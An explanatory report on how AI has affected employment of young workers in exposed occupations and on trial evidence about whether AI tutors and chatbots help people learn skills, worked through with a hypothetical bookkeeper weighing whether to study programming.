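Employment has changed more than pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much a large language model could help with or take over their tasks.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. The exposed jobs now employ about 19 per cent fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the others.

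The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, so their losses barely affect the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for all occupations.

The gap came from hiring, not from firms laying off more young people in exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in those jobs as in the least exposed ones. The gap is therefore more relevant to someone learning a skill than to someone already paid for it.

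The bookkeeper is 30, and the gap is much smaller at her age. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment growth was 5 to 7 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, depending on the sample, and only the larger figure is statistically significant. But many 30-year-olds in exposed occupations have several years of experience in them, while she would be applying as a beginner, so the figures for people in their early twenties may be a better guide to her chances.

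How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its AI model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of requests to do a task in an occupation. Requests for help had no clear relationship with employment among young people and a small positive one among workers over 40. This pattern is better evidence that AI plays a part than the overall gap is, because a general slump in office jobs would not obviously differ between the two kinds of use.

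### Why average pay has hardly moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among young new hires, inflation-adjusted starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, regardless of age. The records exclude bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, so they could miss some of the change. Salaries also tend to adjust slowly.

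Average pay can hold steady while the return to schooling falls, if the pay of more and less educated workers moves closer together.

Steady pay can also mislead a beginner, because she earns the salary only if someone hires her. Suppose an hour of study would add $20 a year to the bookkeeper's pay in a programming job. If she has an 80 per cent chance of getting such a job, the hour is worth $16 a year on average. If her chance drops to 60 per cent, the hour is worth $12, even though the advertised salary is the same.

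### Other possible causes of the employment gap

As soon as the first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, critics offered other explanations for its findings (Fortune, 2026). For example, US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms may hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22 to 25.

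| Allowing for | Shortfall in the most exposed group |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

In the payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the relationship between AI exposure and employment, and accounting for remote work makes a modest one. But a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much of the relationship. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with their payroll data and still found a role for AI exposure, so the disagreement is probably due to differences between the datasets.

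Adjusting for education halves the gap, and adjusting for all three factors leaves 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI may do the most damage to graduate jobs because it is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Or young graduates may have done badly for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. But among occupations that employ few graduates, employment also fell in the most exposed ones, so problems at universities can't be the whole explanation.

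A simple return to normal after a pandemic boom would not explain the whole gap. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the reversal was already complete.

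Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's payroll sample than of the wider economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. In the payroll data, it grew by 13.2 points over the same period. The 19 per cent gap may therefore be much too large for the country as a whole.

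### France and Canada

In France, too, hiring of young people has slowed most in occupations exposed to AI. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), covers permanent contracts. The figures below, from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, compare March 2026 with November 2022 for workers aged 21 to 29.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
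|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Employers in the most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. Part of this fall is because fewer young people are leaving those jobs, which leaves employers with fewer posts to refill. The number of jobs has therefore probably fallen by much less than 28 per cent.

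Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. That comparison could miss an effect, because many of the other firms also use AI. Genre and Parpais analysed a Banque de France survey and found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada also sees little sign of a large effect, but its *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports some indications that certain people find it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

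The results differ partly because the studies address different questions. Statistics Canada examined whether AI explains the overall decline in youth hiring. The American and French studies compared how young people fared in exposed occupations and in others. A weak economy can reduce hiring everywhere while AI reduces it further in some occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that AI has not caused widespread job losses. The studies also use different age groups and measures of exposure, so their figures would differ somewhat even if the labour markets were identical.

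Companies' own explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's effect. The French Treasury warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. The Treasury also considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on employment.

### Skilled work across the whole economy

AI could reduce demand for particular skills while raising demand for skilled workers in general. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates how AI interacts with skilled labour across the US economy. It treats AI as a separate kind of capital, measured by the specialised chips that run it. The quality-adjusted price of these chips fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. The stock of them grew from $15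 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars.

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI and a bundle of high-skilled labour and equipment. An elasticity just below 1 means AI barely counts as a complement to the bundle, and its share of firms' combined spending on the two falls slightly as AI gets cheaper.

It also describes an economy with little AI, whose weight in production is only about 2.4 per cent. The stock of AI has grown so fast that the relationship could change. In the model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1 per cent, while doubling AI's weight in production lowers output by about 1.9 per cent, because firms then depend on an input they have too little of.

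The model puts all high-skilled workers in one group, so the estimate could come out below 1 even if AI made surgeons more valuable and programmers less so. The estimate is a reason to doubt that AI is replacing skilled work in general, but it gives the bookkeeper no information about programming.

### Translators and programmers

Translators and interpreters are among the most exposed occupations in the French study, along with journalists and word-processing operators. The 28 per cent fall in hiring is an average for the whole group, so the fall for translators could be much larger or smaller.

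The figure also leaves out freelancers, because it counts only permanent contracts. Suppose a freelance translator's clients start sending her machine translations to correct, at half her old fee. The price of her skill has fallen, but she has not lost a job and no firm has cancelled a vacancy. She would not appear in the American payroll data either, since they cover full-time employees.

Her pay will depend on what the remaining work requires, as it did for the clerks in Autor and Thompson's historical data. Checking whether a translated contract means the same as the original takes thorough knowledge of both languages. If clients come to trust the machine's wording and only want someone to fix the layout, many more people could do the job.

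The French statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States, apparently mostly among young entrants. The value the industry adds to the economy is still rising, which makes it less likely that the decline is simply due to lower demand for software. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were doing some of the work of beginners.

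The changes extend beyond programming to other office work, though programming may be an early and visible case. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from their data, the gap for young workers was almost unchanged. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found nearly the same fall in the return to schooling without those occupations. The changes may also affect the bookkeeper's present job, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues list bookkeeping clerks among the occupations with relatively high exposure to AI.

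In the ADP records, base pay for software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has shrunk recently. One possible reason for the faster growth is that firms cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits. Suppose a company employs ten young developers at $70,000 and ten at $90,000, so the average is $80,000. If five of the lower-paid developers leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $83,300, even though nobody has had a raise and the company has five fewer jobs that beginners might have got.

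## Whether AI makes skills easier to learn

AI makes a skill easier to learn if it helps a learner gain more from one more hour of study, and if she keeps that gain when she works without AI. Peterson assumes in his model that AI does this, and does it more for some skills than for others. Trials test the assumption only indirectly, because most compare what students with and without AI know at the end of a session or course. Students with AI can know more at the end even if their last hour taught them no more than it would have without AI.

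Let *S(t, K)* be the skill that a learner can use without AI after studying for *t* hours with an amount *K* of AI. Educational complementarity means that ∂*S*/∂*t*, the skill she gains from one more hour of study, rises as *K* rises.

### Three learning curves

Suppose the bookkeeper has 2√*t* points of programming skill after studying alone for *t* hours. After 100 hours she has 20 points, and the next hour adds a tenth of a point. At $200 a year for each point, as before, that hour is worth $20 a year.

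An AI tutor might explain a learner's mistakes so well that she learns 50 per cent more in each hour. Another product might save her 44 hours by installing her software and clearing up the usual beginner's confusions, after which she would study as before. Or a coding assistant might do three-quarters of every exercise for her, so that she gets only a quarter of the practice.

| | Skill after *t* hours | After 25 hours | After 100 hours | Gain from the next hour | Yearly value of that hour |
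|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2√*t* | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | $20 |
| Tutor | 3√*t* | 15 | 30 | 0.15 | $30 |
| Head start | 2√(*t* + 44) | 16.6 | 24 | 0.08 | $17 |
| AI does most of the exercise | 2√(*t*/4) | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | $10 |

Only the tutor provides educational complementarity. The head start is still useful, since the bookkeeper reaches 24 points after 100 hours instead of 144. But it puts her further along a learning curve that flattens, so she learns less from another hour than she would have without AI. If the product instead added 4 points to her skill at every stage, the next hour would be worth the same $20 as before.

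After 25 hours, students with the head start would score 6.6 points higher than students studying alone, and students with the tutor would score 5 points higher. Later, the lead from the head start shrinks to 4 points, while the tutor's grows to 10. The most informative trials would therefore test students several times or vary how long they study.

*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated analysis of studies on AI in mathematics learning, estimates a benefit of 0.39 standard deviations after one hour with AI, plus 0.14 each time the hours double, which comes to 0.95 after sixteen hours. The benefit would grow like this if AI worked as a tutor, but the estimate comes from comparing programmes of different lengths, which may have differed in other ways too. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which also pools earlier studies, found no significant difference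 between longer and shorter programmes.

### When AI does the exercise

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), 839 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics online. One group had GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, another had a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers, and a third had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI. *CauProphet* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that analyses experiments, reanalyses the trial's data. The figures below are differences from the group without AI, in points out of 100.

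| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| Hints only | +36.1 | −0.4 |

Using the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by between 1.0 and 9.8 points, allowing for the margin of error. There was no detectable difference in exam scores between students who received only hints and those who practised alone, even though the hints raised practice scores more than twice as much as the chatbot did.

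GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer trial shows a similar split between homework and exam scores. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students in a course on mathematical proof got an AI chatbot and AI feedback on their homework several weeks before the other 78 did. During those weeks, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the other group's. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the other group averaged 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

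Shen and Tamkin's experiment with software developers found a larger loss, of 0.74 standard deviations on the quiz, which they took without AI. The researchers watched screen recordings to see how the developers used the AI assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
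| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The group without AI averaged 67 per cent. Most of the developers who used the assistant thoughtfully therefore learned about as much as they might have without it, and only two did much better. The slowest users learned least, so spending more time on the task didn't guarantee learning. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

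The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned to debug. This is discouraging for beginners, because debugging is one of the skills that would gain value if AI took over only routine coding.

The experiment also gave participants little reason to learn, whereas the bookkeeper is studying because she wants the skill. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible. Anthropic notes that participants knew a quiz would follow, but they faced no penalty for doing badly on it.

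In an unsupervised online trial, people in the no-AI group can also use AI secretly, which could hide a real difference between the groups. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway, some after an explicit warning. The researchers then moved to another platform where they could record screens.

### How help reduces effort

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use a model to explain how help can leave people less skilled. A person's work depends on the sum of her skill *s*, her effort *e* and the AI's help *a*. More of any of them improves the work, with diminishing returns, and each unit of effort costs her the same. She adds effort until one more unit would improve the work by less than it costs her. If the total at that point is *x\**, then:

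**effort = x\* − s − a**, or zero if skill and help already add up to *x\** or more

Suppose *x\** is 10 and a beginner has 2 units of skill. Without AI, she puts in 8 units of effort. If AI supplies 4 units of help, she reduces her effort by the same amount, to 4 units, and her finished work is as good as before.

In the model, effort also raises a person's chance of moving up to a higher skill level, and people slip back at a steady rate. Suppose that each month a beginner has a 1 per cent chance of becoming skilled, plus one percentage point for each unit of effort, and a skilled person has a 3 per cent chance of slipping back.

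| AI help | Beginner's effort | Monthly chance of becoming skilled | Share of people who are skilled in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 5% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 1% | 25% |

Aouad and colleagues prove that more help never raises the long-run level of skill in this model. More help can also lower average output if skill depends strongly on effort and people forget quickly. If they forget very slowly, nearly everyone eventually becomes skilled, and help does little damage.

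The result depends on people being short-sighted, because a beginner who cared about next year's skill would keep practising even when AI could do the task. The result also depends on every unit of effort being equally tiring. If each extra unit is more tiring than the last, she reduces her effort by less than one unit for each unit of help from AI, and some of the help goes into better work.

The model also leaves out teaching. In it, AI can replace a learner's effort, but it can't make an hour of effort more instructive the way a tutor could. Contractor and Reyes include both uses of AI in a model of a student writing an essay. Explanations from AI make reading more productive, so she reads more. But if AI writes the essay, her own work no longer improves it, so she reads and writes less. She is more likely to have AI write the essay if it writes much better than she does, and less likely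 if she values the knowledge.

Better AI therefore might not produce better-educated students. It may explain a topic more clearly, but it also writes a more tempting essay.

A 2026 study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes discuss, fits the effort explanation. Among students who used AI, exam scores fell most for those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same as non-users. Fast finishers may have cared less about the subject to begin with, but the pattern is hard to explain if AI itself confuses students.

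### Trials of AI tutors

In autumn 2023, 194 physics students at Harvard learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students work through problems with instructors on hand. Kestin, Miller and colleagues designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024). In the version published in 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, they reported that students learned significantly more from the tutor in less time.

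The class was a demanding comparison because its instructors had refined their methods over many years. But the trial covered only two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, and Harvard (2024) described the benefit as applying to students' first substantial introduction to difficult material. Results from a first lesson can't show whether the tutor would also make later lessons more productive, so students may have gained either a head start or a faster rate of learning.

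Two trials in African schools, both summarised by Contractor and Reyes, lasted longer. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly chose some of 759 secondary students to practise English with Microsoft Copilot in after-school sessions led by teachers. These students later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others on an English test without AI, and 0.21 higher on the school's regular end-of-term exam. Part of the gain may be due to the extra teaching time the sessions provided.

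A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone by Google's LearnLM team avoids most of this problem. It randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to continue as usual or to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, so AI replaced ordinary lesson time. In an analysis of 1,423 pupils, those assigned to use Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI. This is better evidence that AI can help pupils learn more per hour, although Google was testing its own product.

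*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent trial, which covered 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term. They measured learning with exams that barred AI, typically on paper and under supervision.

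Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers counted students equally, and by 0.26 when they counted classes equally. An increase of 0.32 would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Both estimates have wide margins of error, from 0.06 to 0.59 for the first and from 0.02 to 0.51 for the second. The researchers detected no change in attendance, homework completion or similar measures, so a large increase in study time probably doesn't explain the higher scores, though the records omit much of what students do outside class.

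Li and colleagues attribute their success to the instructors, who knew where their students struggled. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before giving an answer. But an instructor who spends weeks designing an AI tutor may also think harder about the rest of the course, and the trial cannot separate that from the effect of the AI.

### Compared with a human tutor

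*StudentBench* gave students one hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then tested them without help. The study ran in summer 2026 with 13 AI tutors, most of them much newer than the models in the early trials. Students who had an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27.

That comparison is between an hour of study and no study, so it doesn't show whether an hour with AI is better than an hour with a textbook. The comparison with human tutors is more useful, because both groups studied for an hour. On average, the AI group gained 0.58 points less, a difference small enough for the researchers to treat the two groups' gains as equivalent. For the verbal questions alone, the data were not precise enough to establish equivalence.

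One AI tutor matched the human tutors for about 7 cents a session, while the study put a human tutor's price at $75 an hour. Suppose either tutor would make an hour of the bookkeeper's study 50 per cent more productive, which adds $10 a year to her pay. She would take seven and a half years to earn back the human tutor's fee but less than three days to earn back the cost of the AI, so AI could make her study more productive simply because she can afford it.

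*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested AI tutoring with 165 pupils in British schools on the Eedi mathematics platform. Pupils helped by Google's LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who had only human tutors. The trial was small and exploratory, but the result is encouraging because pupils couldn't solve these problems by remembering earlier answers.

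### How much faster people learn

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials, not including their own, that compared how students who learned with and without AI did on tests taken without it. The students who learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. AI therefore helps students learn on average, but by much less than it helps them complete assignments.

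The formula for the return to learning time needs this result expressed as a value for learning productivity, *a*. Contractor and Reyes's experiment allows a rough estimate because both groups studied for the same time. Students without AI answered 30.6 per cent of questions correctly before studying and 56.3 per cent afterwards, a gain of 25.7 points. Access to AI added 7.2 points, or 28 per cent of that gain, so *a* was about 1.28.

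A week later, students without AI were still 19.4 points above their starting score, and the AI group was another 3.9 points ahead, so *a* is about 1.2. These figures are approximate because the tests had different questions, and the 3.9-point difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The later figure is still more reliable, because some students broke the rules on the first test, and more of them were in the AI group. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate benefit from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. The researchers found no violations on the test a week later.

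Learners may greatly overestimate how much AI helps them learn. Students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close. It would help the bookkeeper to try an AI tutor for a few weeks and test herself without it before she plans a year of study around it.

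### Which designs work better

How a tool responds to mistakes affects how much students learn. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested AI explanations of each student's errors and found no detectable benefit over generic explanations. Neither kind reliably beat just showing the correct answer. A Socratic tutor, which asked questions until the student reached the answer, did improve learning of the skills students practised.

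But students with the Socratic tutor spent nearly twice as long practising. On the bookkeeper's curve, doubling the hours raises skill by 41 per cent without any AI. The tutor may therefore have worked by getting students to practise longer, which is valuable but different from helping them learn more per hour. The students also reported more interest and less frustration, so the extra time probably felt like less of a burden.

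Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some learners towards using it to understand the material. In four, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a structured programming tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on how to learn with AI led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their scores.

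Restricting AI can also reduce how much students learn. In a Berlin experiment, economics students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who get stuck early may need help before they can make any useful effort.

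AI seems to work better alongside a teacher than instead of one. *LLAMA LIMA* estimates a benefit of 0.68 standard deviations in mathematics when AI supplemented ordinary teaching, 0.21 when students used it on its own, and 0.09 when it replaced teachers. Students who use AI in addition to lessons often study for more hours, so these figures probably exaggerate the difference in learning per hour.

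More powerful models have not clearly helped students learn more. The analysis of higher education found no significant difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4. In *StudentBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same learning as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Explaining school mathematics may already be easy for most current models. If so, the remaining difficulty is getting the student to think.

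### Differences between subjects

The table gives results from some of the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled. All of them compare students who had AI with students who did not, on tests taken without AI.

| Subject | Students | Use of AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 839 in Turkey | Ordinary chatbot | −0.19 |
| | | Hints only | −0.01 |
| Mathematics | 1,423 in Sierra Leone | Guided tutor in lessons | 0.26 |
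| Physics | 349 in China | Hints or feedback on physics problems | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| English | 759 in Nigeria | Sessions led by teachers | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Esperanto | 572 in Britain | Free use of ChatGPT | 0.04 |
| | | ChatGPT with written advice | −0.12 |
| Programming | 275 in Munich | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| | | Structured tutor | −0.07 |
| Programming | 176 in Germany | ChatGPT during practice, two experiments | 0.25 and 0.42 |
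| Orthopaedics | 110 in China | ChatGPT for a week of revision | 0.40 |
| Construction engineering | 95 undergraduates | Free use of AI | 0.09 |
| | | AI with a structured set of prompts | 0.86 |

The way students use AI appears to matter more than what they study, at least in the subjects researchers have tested. Results vary about as much within a subject as between subjects. The same AI assistant had almost no effect on engineering students who used it freely and a very large effect on those who followed set prompts. The analysis of higher education found no significant difference between disciplines.

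This evidence gives little support to the idea that AI teaches programming especially well. Maier and colleagues estimate that learning programming with AI has an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though some of the studies they pooled let students use AI in the exam. Neither of the two positive results for programming in the table is statistically significant on its own. Many of these studies used older models and let students have the answers, so a well-designed tutor could do better. Li and colleagues' successful trial included courses in machine learning and data analysis, but it was too small to give a separate result for them. For the bookkeeper, *a* could plausibly still be close to 1.

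### Skills that researchers have hardly tested

Peterson argues that AI helps most with skills that have clear rules and easily marked answers, and teachers in his survey expected the same. The trials can't confirm this because they mostly test skills of that kind. It is easy to mark whether a student has solved an equation, but much harder to mark how well she calms an angry customer or decides which of two conflicting instructions to follow. AI might be poor at teaching such skills, or a patient partner for practising them. In Li and colleagues' trial, eight classes used AI to play clients or other people with a stake in a decision, but the researchers could not measure the effect of that exercise separately.

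Evidence on manual skills is thin too. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery, with 268 people in total. Experts rated the people tutored by AI slightly higher than those taught by human experts, by 0.20 points, but the review rates the certainty of this result as low. In a small trial in Wuhan, 187 dental students prepared for a week with instructional videos. The half who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a virtual-reality test of their operating technique. All of these studies used simulations, and a plumber or a nurse also has to learn how real pipes and patients differ from simulated ones.

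The tests also came soon after the teaching. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before testing, and the longest of the main trials tested students at the end of a term. But the bookkeeper would need her programming skill for years and would learn much of it on the job, where nobody would pay her to practice on tasks that AI can finish faster.

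## When the fall in pay outweighs easier learning

AI makes studying a skill less rewarding if it cuts the pay for the skill by a larger factor than it speeds up learning. Suppose *t* hours of study would give a learner *h(t)* units of skill without AI, and her decision is too small to affect anyone's wages. Her return to learning time is then *w* × *a* × *h′(t)*, where *w* is the skill wage and *a* is learning productivity, as before. AI doesn't change *h′(t)*, so the return rises or falls with *w* × *a*.

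If the wage falls by 20 per cent, learning productivity has to rise by 25 per cent to make up for it, because the gain applies only to the remaining 80 per cent of the wage. The gap between the two figures widens quickly as the wage falls further.

| Fall in the skill wage | Gain in learning productivity that makes up for it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |

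In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI raised learning productivity by about 20 per cent, judging by the test a week later. That would make up for a wage fall of up to about 17 per cent. The programming trials are consistent with no gain. If there is none, any fall in the wage would make the bookkeeper's evenings of study less rewarding.

### Hours, skill and whether she is better off

A lower return to study does not settle whether she will study for fewer hours, end up with less skill or be worse off. The answers depend on her learning curve and on what an hour costs her. Let *h(t)* be *t* to the power *b*, with *b* between 0 and 1, so that studying 1 per cent longer adds *b* per cent to her skill. Each hour costs her *c* dollars' worth of free time, and *w* now stands for what a unit of skill pays over all the years she uses it. She studies until one more hour is worth only what it costs:

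**w × a × b × t^(b − 1) = c**

Solving for *t* gives the hours she chooses:

**hours = (w × a × b / c)^(1/(1 − b))**

Her skill is *a* times those hours to the power *b*. For small percentage changes in *a* and *w*, with *c* constant, this gives:

**percentage rise in hours = (gain in a − fall in w) / (1 − b)**

**percentage rise in skill = (gain in a − b × fall in w) / (1 − b)**

She studies more hours only if the gain in learning productivity exceeds the fall in the wage. Her skill rises if the gain exceeds just *b* times the fall, because she learns more from each hour she still studies.

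Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the bookkeeper has 2√*t* points of skill after *t* hours without AI, as before. Each point adds $200 a year to her pay. She expects to use the skill for five years, so each point earns her $1,000 in total, and she values an hour of her evening at $50. AI then raises learning productivity by 30 per cent and cuts the wage by 40 per cent.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
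| Hours of study | 400 | 243 | −39% |
| Skill in points | 40 | 40.6 | +1% |
| Extra pay over five years | $40,000 | $24,336 | −39% |
| Cost of her study time | $20,000 | $12,168 | −39% |
| What she gains overall | $20,000 | $12,168 | −39% |

She is slightly more skilled but worse off. The shorter course saves her free time worth $7,832, but she loses $15,664 in pay. If she had still studied for 400 hours, she would have reached 52 points and gained only $11,200, so cutting back recovers little of the loss.

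If the wage falls by 40 per cent, learning productivity has to rise by 29 per cent to keep her skill at 40 points and by 67 per cent to keep her studying for 400 hours. If the rise is between those figures, she studies less than before, knows more and gains less from it. The formula for small changes gives 20 per cent for the lower figure, which is too low because a 40 per cent fall is a large change.

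The result for skill depends heavily on *b*. The same changes in pay and learning productivity have these effects on other learning curves:

| *b* | Hours of study | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −27% | +22% |
| 0.5 | −39% | +1% |
| 0.8 | −71% | −52% |

*b* might be low for a new spreadsheet program, which most people learn quickly and then gain little from studying further, and high for a foreign language, in which people keep improving with practice. A trial in which students learn 30 per cent faster therefore can't show whether students will end up knowing more once they can choose how long to study.

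Many learners can't choose how many hours to study, because their course has a set length. A 400-hour course would cost the bookkeeper $20,000 of her time and, after both changes, add a total of $31,200 to her pay over five years. She would still take it, and she would finish with 30 per cent more skill than the same course would have given her before AI. She would turn it down only if the pay for the skill fell so far that the course added less than $20,000.

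### When she studies less and is better off

In the example, the bookkeeper is worse off whenever she studies less, because *w* × *a* determines both how long she studies and how well off she is. Other effects of AI can reduce her study time and leave her better off. If AI spares her 44 hours of beginner's confusion and changes nothing else, she studies for 356 hours instead of 400, reaches the same 40 points and is $2,200 better off.

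AI may also raise pay that doesn't depend on her skill. In the model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, AI can raise everyone's wages while reducing the extra pay for knowledge. If AI raised the bookkeeper's basic pay by $2,000 a year, she would gain $10,000 over five years. She would still study for only 243 hours, but she would be $2,168 better off than before AI.

In the moderate scenario of Althoff and Reichardt's simulation, skills pay less and people accumulate less of them, yet current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 per cent rise in lifetime wages. The least skilled gain most. The gains vary most among older workers, since only some already have skills and occupations that suit an economy with AI. The size of the gains is doubtful because the simulation assumes that everyone can adopt AI at no cost, but it still shows that living standards can rise while skills pay less.

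AI can also change the cost of an hour of learning, which is the pay a worker gives up. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets*, models workers who divide their time between earning and learning from age 22 to 65. If AI lowered their present and future pay in the same proportion, the cost of learning and the return on it would both fall, and they would have little reason to change their hours. If they expect only their future pay to fall, they cut back on learning immediately. Valdes-Bobes has not yet estimated the model. It takes schooling as given when people start work, so it applies to learning during a career and not to the choice of a degree.

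The bookkeeper's present job is also exposed to AI. Suppose she could otherwise spend her evenings on overtime, which used to pay $50 an hour and now pays $39. She would go back to studying for 400 hours despite the lower pay for programming, because she would give up less overtime pay to do it.

### Two skills that compete for the same time

In Peterson's model, the cost of studying one skill is the time it takes from another. A planner divides a fixed number of hours between skill A, which AI both teaches well and replaces, and skill B, which it affects less. An informed planner, who foresees how AI will change wages, gives A more time as long as its last hour is worth more than B's. When the stock of AI grows slightly, the difference in value between those two hours changes by the sum of a wage term and a teaching term:

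**wage term = w_A′ × ∂f_A/∂t_A − w_B′ × ∂f_B/∂t_B**

**teaching term = g′ × (w_A × ∂²f_A/∂t_A∂K_e − w_B × ∂²f_B/∂t_B∂K_e)**

The symbols with a B mean the same for skill B as those with an A do for skill A.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w_A | Pay for one unit of skill A |
| w_A′ | Change in that pay when the stock of AI, K, grows by one unit |
| t_A | Hours of study given to skill A |
| f_A | Amount of skill A that a student ends up with |
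| ∂f_A/∂t_A | Skill A gained from one more hour |
| K_e | Amount of AI used in teaching, which grows with K |
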